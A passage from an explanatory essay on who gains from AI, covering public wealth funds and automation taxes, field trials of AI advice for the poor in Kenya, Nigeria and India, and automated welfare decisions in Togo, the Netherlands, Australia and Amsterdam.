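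Equal shares can become unequal in other ways. In the model by Moll and colleagues, households lose their wealth at random, and those that avoid a loss pull ahead. In reality, poor people are also more likely to have to sell their shares when a car breaks down or a child falls ill. A public fund avoids this because no individual can sell their share.

Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, thinks a share of the income would not be enough. An AI system optimizes for whatever measurable goal its controllers choose, and because people want different things, almost any choice creates winners and losers. He argues for democratic control of those goals, and of the data and computing power behind them. A fund that collects dividends and leaves every decision to the companies wouldn't provide that control.

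### Taxes on capital and computing

All these schemes need money, and in most rich countries a large part of tax revenue comes from wages. In an October 2025 report, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff proposed a robot tax on large companies. The same month, the AI company Anthropic published a list of possible policies, including taxes on computing or AI output and national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

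Taxing computing is attractive partly because data centres are large and fairly easy to count. But the tax would fall on a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as on a firm that uses it to replace clerks, and some of the computing could move abroad. A tax on profits targets the winners more accurately, though companies are good at shifting profits to other countries.

Parr doubts that many people would choose a tax on automation as a form of insurance. It would slow the adoption of machines that make goods cheaper and unpleasant jobs easier, and everyone would lose some of those benefits. A temporary tax may still be justified. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a government that can't compensate displaced workers directly should tax robots while people too old to change occupation are still working, and drop the tax once they have retired.

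The model by Moll and colleagues includes a tax on capital income, which the government pays back in equal amounts to every household. They set the tax at zero when they matched the model to American data. By a rough calculation from their formulas, a tax of about 19 per cent would cancel automation's effect on the return to wealth. If output per household starts at 100, of which 65.5 goes to wages, automation without the tax raises output to about 111 and leaves the average wage at about 65.

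With the tax, owners build fewer machines, so output reaches only about 104 and the average wage falls to 59. But every household also receives 8.6, so one with average wages and no savings ends up with 68. A household on half the average wage goes from about 33 to 38. Most of the extra output is never produced, yet people without wealth are better off than before automation.

A household with no work would have only the 8.6, about an eighth of the old average wage. So a tax that offsets low-paid workers' losses can still leave people without wages in deep poverty, unless the government gives them more than an equal share.

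### If the state no longer needs workers

Each of these policies needs a government willing to guarantee a minimum standard of living to people who don't work. Some writers on AI expect that full automation would remove much of a government's reason to do so.

States have had selfish reasons to look after their people. They needed soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers, and workers could strike. When Britain recruited for the Boer War around 1900, the army found many volunteers too unhealthy to serve. The resulting alarm helped bring in free school meals in 1906. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries raised taxes on the rich most sharply during the mass wars of the twentieth century, when governments were asking ordinary people to fight.

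If machines did all the work, generated the government's revenue and fought its wars, a strike would threaten nobody. A state that spent money on its people could also fall behind a rival that spent the same money on more machines. The minimum living standard for people without work might then be no better than in *Manna*, where the unemployed are housed in bare government dormitories made of Terrafoam.

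States that live on oil are a partial comparison for AI, since an oilfield produces a lot of money with few workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after it found oil, while most of its people remained poor. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic, so the harm may have more to do with the governments that happened to find oil than with the oil itself.

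The Gulf monarchies fit the argument badly. Qatar and Kuwait hardly need their citizens' labour, yet they give citizens free health care, schooling and well-paid public jobs. Migrants do most of the private-sector work and have far weaker protection. So a state can need a group's labour and still treat the workers badly if it can easily replace any one of them. Rulers seem generous to citizens partly because citizens could cause trouble and partly because there are few of them.

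Norway is the usual counterexample to the oil comparison. It was already a democracy with an honest administration when companies found oil there in 1969. It taxed their profits heavily, at 78 per cent in recent decades, and saved much of the money for everyone. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would survive full automation, because the country still needed its teachers, nurses and engineers, and still taxed their wages.

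Voting is a better reason for hope. Retired people do little paid work, but governments in rich democracies spend about 8 per cent of national income on their pensions. Old people vote, and younger voters expect to be old one day. If most people lost their work to machines, most voters would want a generous minimum standard of living. But a vote protects people only while officials, police and soldiers carry out the result. At present, a government that ignored an election would need many of those people to cooperate, and they could refuse. Replacing them with machines that obeyed only their owners would remove that protection.

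The income floor might also become so cheap that nobody would bother to fight it. US output is about $97,000 a person, so giving everyone $20,000 a year would take about a fifth of it. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would take about 2 per cent, though the payment would have to rise if machines pushed up the price of things like land and energy. But low cost alone is not enough. Rich countries give only about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in foreign aid, although small sums make a large difference to people on $2 a day, who have no vote in those countries.

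The claim that full automation would leave no reason to protect people is too strong, at least for citizens of a working democracy. It is much more plausible for people in dictatorships and in poor countries that own none of the machines. Even in democracies, people without work would depend more on the vote because they could no longer strike. That is a good reason to set up wealth funds and legal rights to income while workers still have some bargaining power, though these laws could be weakened later. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend to residents by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so.

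## Whether AI brings better services to the poorest

People can gain from AI without receiving money if it gives them services they couldn't get before. Expert advice is scarce in poor countries because doctors, teachers and agronomists take years to train. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), one government farm adviser in Nigeria may have to serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers. In-person advice can cost $30 to $35 per farmer a year, but automated phone services can deliver advice for as little as 15 cents.

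Cheap advice from AI should matter most to people who had none. Even mediocre medical advice could be a big improvement for somebody who has never seen a doctor, though it would add little for a patient who already has a good one. To get that advice, she needs a phone she can charge, a signal, and a system that handles her language. Somebody also has to act on the advice. A farmer who learns which fertilizer her maize needs still has to buy it. People who lack one of these things often lack the others too, so the people cheap advice could help most are also the most likely to go without it.

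### The World Bank's case for small systems

The World Bank argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It would rather most of them adapt existing systems to local conditions than build their own leading models, since the biggest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. Many of the adapted systems would be what it calls *small AI*, which includes models that run offline on a phone and larger ones that people reach by text message or voice call. In Ghana, an AI maths tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Students who used it for an hour a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each.

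Systems built for rich countries can fail elsewhere in ordinary ways. One tool for reading eye scans rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Another recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it had learned from medical practice in high-income countries. That advice could do more harm than good to patients who pay for their own tests.

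The World Bank also estimates, in a 2026 press release, that generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2 per cent of jobs in the poorer countries and 18.7 per cent in the richer ones. So for every job at risk, about 3.6 could benefit in poorer countries, but only 1.3 in richer ones.

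The figure of 4.5 per cent is low partly because poor countries have few office jobs, and a farm labourer gains nothing from a chatbot being unable to do her work. Both estimates also describe what AI could do, and the harm may come first. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* describes a 135-country background study for the report. The study found that developing economies may see disruption before productivity gains, partly because their digital infrastructure is weaker. A call centre in Manila already has the computers and connections it would need to replace its staff with AI, while a village clinic may lack both.

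In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the potential growth rate of advanced economies from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year, and that of developing countries from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent. Rich countries would gain three times as much. Someone who judges by the least fortunate could still welcome this, as long as the extra growth in developing countries reached their poorest people. But the World Bank warns that AI could widen the gaps between countries, increase inequality within them and concentrate market power. It adds that the countries with the most to gain seem to be the least prepared. More than 80 countries have published national AI strategies, but Rwanda is the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

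### How few of the poorest use AI

The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that about 2.2 billion people are still offline and that less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries. The World Bank also reports that by April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Because these percentages count only people who are already online, 0.7 per cent is fewer than two in every thousand people in a country where a quarter of the population uses the internet.

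Use has probably grown since then, and it isn't confined to rich countries. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Many of the world's poorest people live in middle-income countries, but a national total doesn't show whether the users are students in Delhi or farm labourers in Bihar.

In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity, and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. Eighty-nine per cent of the region's 10-year-olds couldn't read and understand a simple text, so a text-only chatbot would be of little use to them. Systems that speak could avoid this problem, but only in languages they handle well. The World Bank surveyed 24 governments of low- and lower-middle-income economies, and more than three-quarters said that AI's limited abilities in local languages were an important barrier.

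The 24 poorest economies also have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*. For basic services, this probably matters less than the lack of electricity, because a clinic can use a data centre in another country but can't run a computer without power.

### The objection from platform work

At its annual meetings in October 2026, the World Bank promoted AI's potential to create "more and better jobs". Simet (2026), in *AI Has a Labor Problem*, replied that the experience of platform workers is a warning. Platform workers find work such as driving, deliveries or freelance jobs through an app, and the company's software often decides who gets each job and what it pays. A reprint of the article, Common Dreams' *How the World Bank Can Ensure AI Jobs Are Really 'Better'* (2026), says workers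 would need a living wage, protection when they are ill or injured, the power to negotiate, and rights they can enforce.

The World Bank's research supports part of this criticism. In 2023 the Bank estimated that as many as 435 million people did gig work online and said that they lacked job protections (The Star, *Online gig work is growing rapidly, but workers lack job protections*, 2023). It also called such work an important source of employment for women and young people where jobs are scarce. According to the 2026 report, the lowest-paid Kenyan data labellers earned barely more than the country's minimum wage of about $1.20 an hour, and the jobs going to developing countries on one major freelance platform fell by 39 per cent in 2025.

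The two sides differ mostly over enforcement. The World Bank advises governments to start with voluntary industry standards and apply existing laws where the standards fall short, while Simet doubts that AI will bring good jobs without strong regulation. Voluntary standards look like weak protection for people a platform can replace in minutes. But a government that can't enforce its current labour laws may achieve little by passing new ones.

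AI advice may still help poor people, but given this objection, it is a mistake to count only the advice. A family could get better farming tips from a chatbot and still end up poorer if a daughter loses her freelance translation work to AI.

### Business advice in Kenya

Field trials give more direct evidence of who gains. In the Kenyan trial mentioned earlier, AI advice helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. A randomly chosen half received a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, and the other half received standard training guides from the International Labour Organization. The trial ran from May to November 2023, according to the researchers' article *How AI Helps the Best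 and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, but both were fairly large. Among owners whose businesses had been doing badly, those with the assistant did nearly 10 per cent worse than those with the guides. Among owners who had been doing well, those with the assistant seem to have done over 15 per cent better.

The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, the weaker ones were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which could cost them money without solving the real problem. The stronger ones tended to pick advice that suited their circumstances. The assistant cost only a few dollars per person, but an owner needed some expertise to use it well.

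An average can hide such a loss. Suppose a weak business makes $50 a month and a strong one makes $200. If the first loses 10 per cent and the second gains 15 per cent, they end up with $45 and $230. Their average rises by 10 per cent, from $125 to $137.50, because 15 per cent of $200 is much more than 10 per cent of $50. The sum of the logarithms of their incomes also rises. But the sum of −1/income falls, and so does the lowest income, so the advice fails any test that gives strong enough priority to the worse off.

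The average result hardly changed in the Kenyan trial, so the average alone could have made the assistant look harmless. It helps to decide before a trial begins which group counts as the worst off, and to report that group's results separately. This requires larger trials, because chance affects the results more in smaller groups. If researchers split 640 owners into equal halves by past performance, each half has only about 160 owners with the assistant.

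GPT-4 is an old model now, and a newer assistant might give fewer generic tips. David Holtz, one of the researchers, says there is some evidence that human coaches can help people choose among the suggestions. But even the weakest owners in this trial had a business and a phone with WhatsApp, so the sample didn't include people with neither, such as some day labourers.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

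Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Patients in Kenya often see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead of a physician. Penda Health, a social enterprise with clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinical officers a system called AI Consult. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and warn them about possible mistakes.

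Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said, crediting AI Consult. She referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and prescribed medicine.

OpenAI and Penda Health studied nearly 40,000 visits for *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) and reported that an AI decision-support system reduced diagnostic errors by 16 per cent and treatment errors by 13 per cent, according to Devex. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

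Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other, but the two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The uncertainty ranged from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so they couldn't rule out that AI made no difference.

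Officers who had AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, and it cost only 4 cents per patient. Better plans didn't clearly lead to better health. This may be partly because about 98 per cent of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. It may also be because officers often didn't fully follow the system's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged about 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent, and the experts thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

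Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with patients' age or sex, but these don't show which patients were poorest. Everyone in the trial had already reached a clinic with trained staff and electronic records, in or near the capital. This group is still useful to study, because 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system. AI Consult could not help the other 40 per cent unless it also helped them reach a clinic.

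Few other trials fill this gap. The World Bank describes a search that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI-based interventions in health care. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and only 17 of those measured its causal effect on health, the quality or quantity of care, or costs.

### After-school English in Nigeria

The results from Nigeria are better. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports a randomized trial in which first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4, to study English for six weeks. Vota (2025), in *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*, writes that the trial involved 800 students and took place in mid-2024. The students attended public schools in Edo State, and teachers supported them during the after-school sessions.

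The programme raised scores on the final test by 0.31 standard deviations. That test included questions about AI and digital skills, which students were bound to pick up by using a chatbot for six weeks, so the gain of 0.23 in English alone is more useful. By the World Bank's rule of thumb, one standard deviation equals at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in poorer countries, so 0.23 would equal about a year. Such a large gain in six weeks probably reflects how little students learn in an ordinary year as much as it reflects the chatbot's effect.

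According to a World Bank post of the same name, students of all levels benefited in this trial, and girls, who had been behind boys, seemed to gain even more. The participants also did better in their end-of-year exams, which covered much more than the six weeks of lessons. This is encouraging, because students sometimes do worse once the help stops. In another experiment that the World Bank cites, students who had used something like ordinary ChatGPT did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it. A version designed to protect learning reduced the problem.

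The teachers may have been important in Edo State, as human coaches might be for business owners. A child alone with a chatbot has nobody to notice if she copies its answers. The trial also included only children who had reached senior secondary school, so it couldn't help children who had left school at 11 or could barely read at that age, who probably have the fewest prospects.

### Forecasts and farming advice in India

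A farmer who knows when the monsoon will come can decide how much to plant and what to spend on seed. In the Indian state of Telangana, the economist Fiona Burlig and her colleagues randomly chose which of 250 villages would receive a forecast of the monsoon's arrival. The World Bank, which describes the forecasts as AI-generated, reports that some farmers responded by spending up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. It estimates that the benefits were more than half those of large irrigation schemes, and a forecast costs far less than a dam.

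A forecast is easy for a farmer to use because it gives her one piece of information rather than a dozen plausible tips to choose from. But the direct gains go to people who have land to plant. Landless labourers are often poorer, and they may lose work if a forecast of late rain persuades farmers to plant less. Farmers could then gain on average while labourers lose, and a survey of farmers alone would miss the labourers' losses.

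The Indian state of Odisha runs a phone service that gives farming advice to more than 7 million farmers. In a randomized evaluation in 2025, the service improved harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. Reducing severe losses is especially valuable because a family that eats what it grows may go hungry after one failed harvest. The service began in 2018 and added AI later, so it is less clear how much of the benefit came from AI.

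Some of the most impressive figures come from weaker evidence. Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, an AI adviser that operates in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't. But they had chosen to use it, and the World Bank warns that such farmers may already have been better managers or had more money for fertilizer. It also warns that a chatbot can invent a pesticide dose. A wrong dose can ruin a crop, which would be hardest on farmers with no savings and no human adviser to check the answer.

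### Services that don't depend on owning a phone

The poorest may gain more from AI systems that they never use themselves. The World Bank expects many governments to find these easier to introduce, because a few trained officials can run them. In Sierra Leone, a tool that helps to manage the supply of medicines increased access to essential medicines by 19 per cent. In the Nigerian state of Oyo, a charity uses AI to decide how to spend a small budget on getting children vaccinated. Some families get a reminder call, while others get a lift to the appointment. Google's flood forecasts are free in 80 countries, and officials can pass on the warnings by radio or loudspeaker. (Choosing who receives cash aid, as Togo has done with the help of AI, is a more delicate task.)

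If the medicine is in stock, it doesn't matter whether the patient can read or speaks a language the system handles, though she still has to reach the clinic. The 19 per cent is an average, and a system that sends scarce medicines to the places with the most patients could leave a remote clinic with fewer than before. A health ministry could check for this by tracking supplies at its worst-stocked clinics as well as the national total.

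## How governments use automated decisions on people who need benefits

Many benefits offices now use software to help decide whom to pay, refuse or investigate. The software usually takes data on each claimant, such as income, address, household and past claims, and turns it into a score. The office sets a threshold, and people who score above it may be paid, refused or investigated, depending on what the score is for.

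Some of these programs use machine learning, which finds patterns in thousands of past cases. Others apply a formula that a clerk could work out on paper. Either kind can leave a family without rent money. Harsh rules and simple automation contributed more than AI did to the two best-documented disasters, in the Netherlands and Australia.

### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2 per cent of them are committing fraud. A screening system catches 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claimants. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudsters, along with 4,900 of the 98,000 honest people. These 4,900 *false positives* make up about 75 per cent of the 6,500 people flagged.

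Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces more names than correctly flagging most of the fraudsters. The share of flagged people who are innocent falls if the office sets a stricter threshold, as in the second row below, or if fraud is more common, as in the third.

| | Fraudsters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of flags |
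|---|---|---|---|
| 2% fraud, catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 75% |
| 2% fraud, catches 50%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,000 | 980 | 49% |
| 10% fraud, catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% |

The 5 per cent is also an average. Suppose a fifth of honest claimants have irregular incomes, which can resemble fraud in the data, and the system wrongly flags 13 per cent of them but only 3 per cent of everyone else. The overall rate is still 5 per cent, but 2,548 of the 4,900 innocent people flagged are in that fifth.

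The harm from wrongly flagging a claimant depends on what the office does next. If an official reviews the file while payments continue, the claimant suffers little. If the office stops payments of $1,000 a month for three months while it investigates, it withholds a total of $14.7 million from 4,900 people who have done nothing wrong.

The risk of a false flag builds up for people who claim benefits for years. If an honest claimant has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged each year, and each year is independent, she has a 40 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in ten years. The years probably aren't independent, because whatever made her data look odd one year is often still there the next. The system will therefore tend to flag fewer people than this, but flag them repeatedly.

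### Finding people to help in Togo

A benefits office can use the same kind of score that flags suspected fraud to find people who need help. When the score selects someone by mistake, that person receives money somebody else needed more. The errors mainly hurt the poor people the system misses. Going without help can be terrible, but they keep whatever they had, while someone wrongly accused of fraud can lose the income she was living on.

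Togo's government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. It had no register of poor households and no time to build one. At first it paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the electoral roll. It then worked with GiveDirectly and a group of researchers to reach the rural poor.

In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (small districts). To find the poorest people within those cantons, they surveyed phone users about their living standards, matched the answers to phone records, and trained a model to predict poverty from the records alone. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), such records typically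 show whom people call and when, which tower carries the call, and how they use mobile money.

The programme could afford to pay 29 per cent of people in the eligible areas. The table shows how many of the poorest 29 per cent of phone users each method would have reached.

| Method | Share of the poorest reached |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% |
| Poorest occupations first | 41% |
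| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 32% |
| Random choice | 30% |
| Informal workers, as in the capital | 22% |

The model did better than anything else the government could have used, but it missed 53 per cent of the people it was meant to identify. This error is less serious than it sounds because many of the people paid by mistake were poor too. More than half of all Togolese lived below the international poverty line, and these were the poorest districts. The researchers also had to measure "true" poverty with a short questionnaire, which explains only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

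A government with a recent register of households should probably use it rather than phone data. In a nationwide simulation, the phone model reached 50 per cent of the poorest, while methods that need a register reached between 54 and 63 per cent. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) reports a smaller difference in Afghanistan, where, among households with a phone, phone data identified the very poor nearly as accurately as data on assets or consumption did.

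Paying everyone who registered would have avoided these errors, but $4 million shared among 154,238 people comes to about $26 each. Aiken and colleagues calculated that larger payments to fewer people did more good, using a formula that gives a dollar more weight when its recipient is poorer. The model needs regular updating, because with data about 18 months old it lost nearly all of its advantage over choosing recipients by district.

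The most obvious group the model missed was people without phones. In rural Togo, 71 per cent of men had a phone but only 33 per cent of women. Aiken and colleagues found that the model didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, but such a check covers only people with phone records. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the warning that digital systems may miss the most marginalised people for this reason.

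Many others never reached the model because they did not complete registration. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the poorest tried and succeeded at the same rates as everyone else, about 14 in every 100 of them would have received money (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). The true figure may be lower, because registering required some reading. More help with registration might have reached more of the poorest than a better algorithm would have.

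### The Dutch childcare allowance

The Dutch childcare allowance repays parents part of what they spend on registered childcare, and the poorest parents get the largest share. For years the tax office, which runs the scheme, applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who hadn't paid her full share of the bill, or couldn't prove she had, lost the entire year's allowance. If she had received €10,000 and left €200 of her share unpaid, she could owe the full €10,000. Because poorer parents received more, they had more to pay back.

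The tax office also scored applications with what it called a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes this as a system for rating the risk that an application was inaccurate. The system adjusted its own scoring based on past cases, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported Amnesty's finding that one of the categories, "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", gave foreign nationals higher scores.

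The tax office also kept data it should have deleted. In 2018 it still held records of a second nationality for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The Dutch privacy regulator called the processing of this data unlawful and discriminatory and later fined the office €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

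The AI scoring model helped choose whose files officials opened, and the choice was discriminatory. But the all-or-nothing rule was not AI. Officials themselves also decided to stop payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency those parents used, and to refuse repayment plans to parents who they said had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Even a perfectly fair and accurate model would have led officials to parents who had made small mistakes, and the rule would then have ruined them.

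The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded thousands of euros from each. NL Times (2024) reported that hundreds of children were taken from their homes as a result, though it is hard to know how many would have been taken anyway. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that the authorities had violated "fundamental principles of the rule of law" and that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation, as quoted by the Associated Press.

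The practice took years to stop. Parents and their lawyers fought individual cases, two journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions, and in October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule it had previously upheld. The junior minister responsible resigned that December. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, the same day it published its reply to the committee, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021). The reply came with a scheme to pay victims a lump sum quickly, already set at €30,000. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

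A second inquiry, in 2024, looked at Dutch fraud policy more widely. It found that cuts and digitisation had made it harder for people who struggled with forms to get help, while stricter laws led offices to punish innocent mistakes more harshly. Together, these changes are bad for the least fortunate, who are more likely to make such mistakes and less able to afford the penalty.

The Dutch had not stopped using such systems, however. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that in November 2024 the privacy regulator found that an algorithm used to check student grants was discriminatory. The algorithm considered type of education, among other factors, and gave vocational students higher risk scores than university students. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop using large-scale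 data analysis to profile people for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated decisions about benefits without using machine learning. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Starting in 2015, the Department of Human Services took a claimant's annual income from tax records and averaged it over the year's fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the claimant had reported for each fortnight on benefits, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). If the average was higher, the department asked the claimant to prove that the reported income was correct, and demanded money back if she couldn't.

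Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, so the averaging formula assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the department will conclude that she should have received only $100 a fortnight and bill her for $6,500 that she does not owe.

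The formula used average income in place of what people actually earned. It would have been right about someone with the same pay all year, but people with steady full-time pay seldom need unemployment benefits. It was most likely to be wrong about casual workers, people between jobs, and students. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who advised the later inquiry, points out that the academic year and the Australian tax year don't coincide, so a student's earnings fall unevenly across the tax year.

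Claimants had to prove they had not been overpaid, which made this worse. The department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a claimant might need payslips from a café that had closed years before. Those who didn't answer got a debt automatically. The government could then take the money from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and it used private debt collectors to pursue some of them.

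According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Some people went hungry, and many documented deaths, including suicides, are connected with the debts.

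Officials were warned in late 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. In 2017 the ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, after an official had misled the investigation.

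The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful. It was also facing court cases by then. It later cancelled the debts and promised to refund what it had collected, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further $112 million. The judge who approved the settlement saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

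Later evidence undermined that judgment. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, obtained thousands of documents that the court had not seen. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

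The new documents also led to a second settlement. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the 2021 orders and approved up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million for compensation. People who repaid false debts can take a fixed $1,750 without evidence or claim their actual losses, including up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Close relatives and partners of people who died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and they became ill as a result. The court expected the fixed payments to be made by February 2027 and the rest by July 2028, about nine years after the scheme ended.

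About 125,000 people had registered for the settlement money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is fewer than a third of the number who received unlawful debts. Some of those who didn't register may have lost little beyond the money already refunded, but compensation that people must apply for can miss the same people as aid that requires an application. A law to protect the payments from tax and benefit deductions passed in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

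### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it built Smart Check, a system meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look before the city paid anything. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the system in 2025, after the city gave them unusually full access to the model and its data.

The city chose a type of model whose scores an official can explain and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It left out nationality, gender and age, and obvious substitutes for them such as postcodes. It also paid outside consultants to look for bias and asked a council of welfare recipients for their opinion. Many of the recipients opposed the whole project because they thought it started from distrust.

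Tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though it had no direct information about nationality. The developers reduced the difference by changing how much weight each past case had in training. In 2023 they ran the new version for three months on real applications, alongside the city's caseworkers. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, having spent about €500,000.

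Automated decisions are hard to make fair partly because fairness has several meanings that can conflict. For example, a system might check two groups of 10,000 claimants, one with 1 per cent fraud and one with 4 per cent. In both groups, it catches 80 per cent of fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people. This is fair in the sense that honest people face the same risk of a false accusation in either group. However, 86 per cent of those flagged in the first group are innocent, compared with 60 per cent in the second. If the city adjusted the system to make those shares equal, honest people would face a higher risk of a false accusation in one group than in the other. Technical work cannot settle which difference matters more, so somebody has to decide.

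Past investigations are also a poor guide to who commits fraud. Caseworkers find problems only where they look, so a model trained on their files partly learns whom they used to suspect. Going back to caseworkers doesn't remove this bias, but it keeps the city from applying one person's habits to every applicant at once.

I still think Amsterdam's project was the best run of these cases. The city tested its system before relying on it, told people what it had found, and ended the project. The experiment cost some money, but the Dutch tax office and the Australian government learned of their errors from people they had already harmed.

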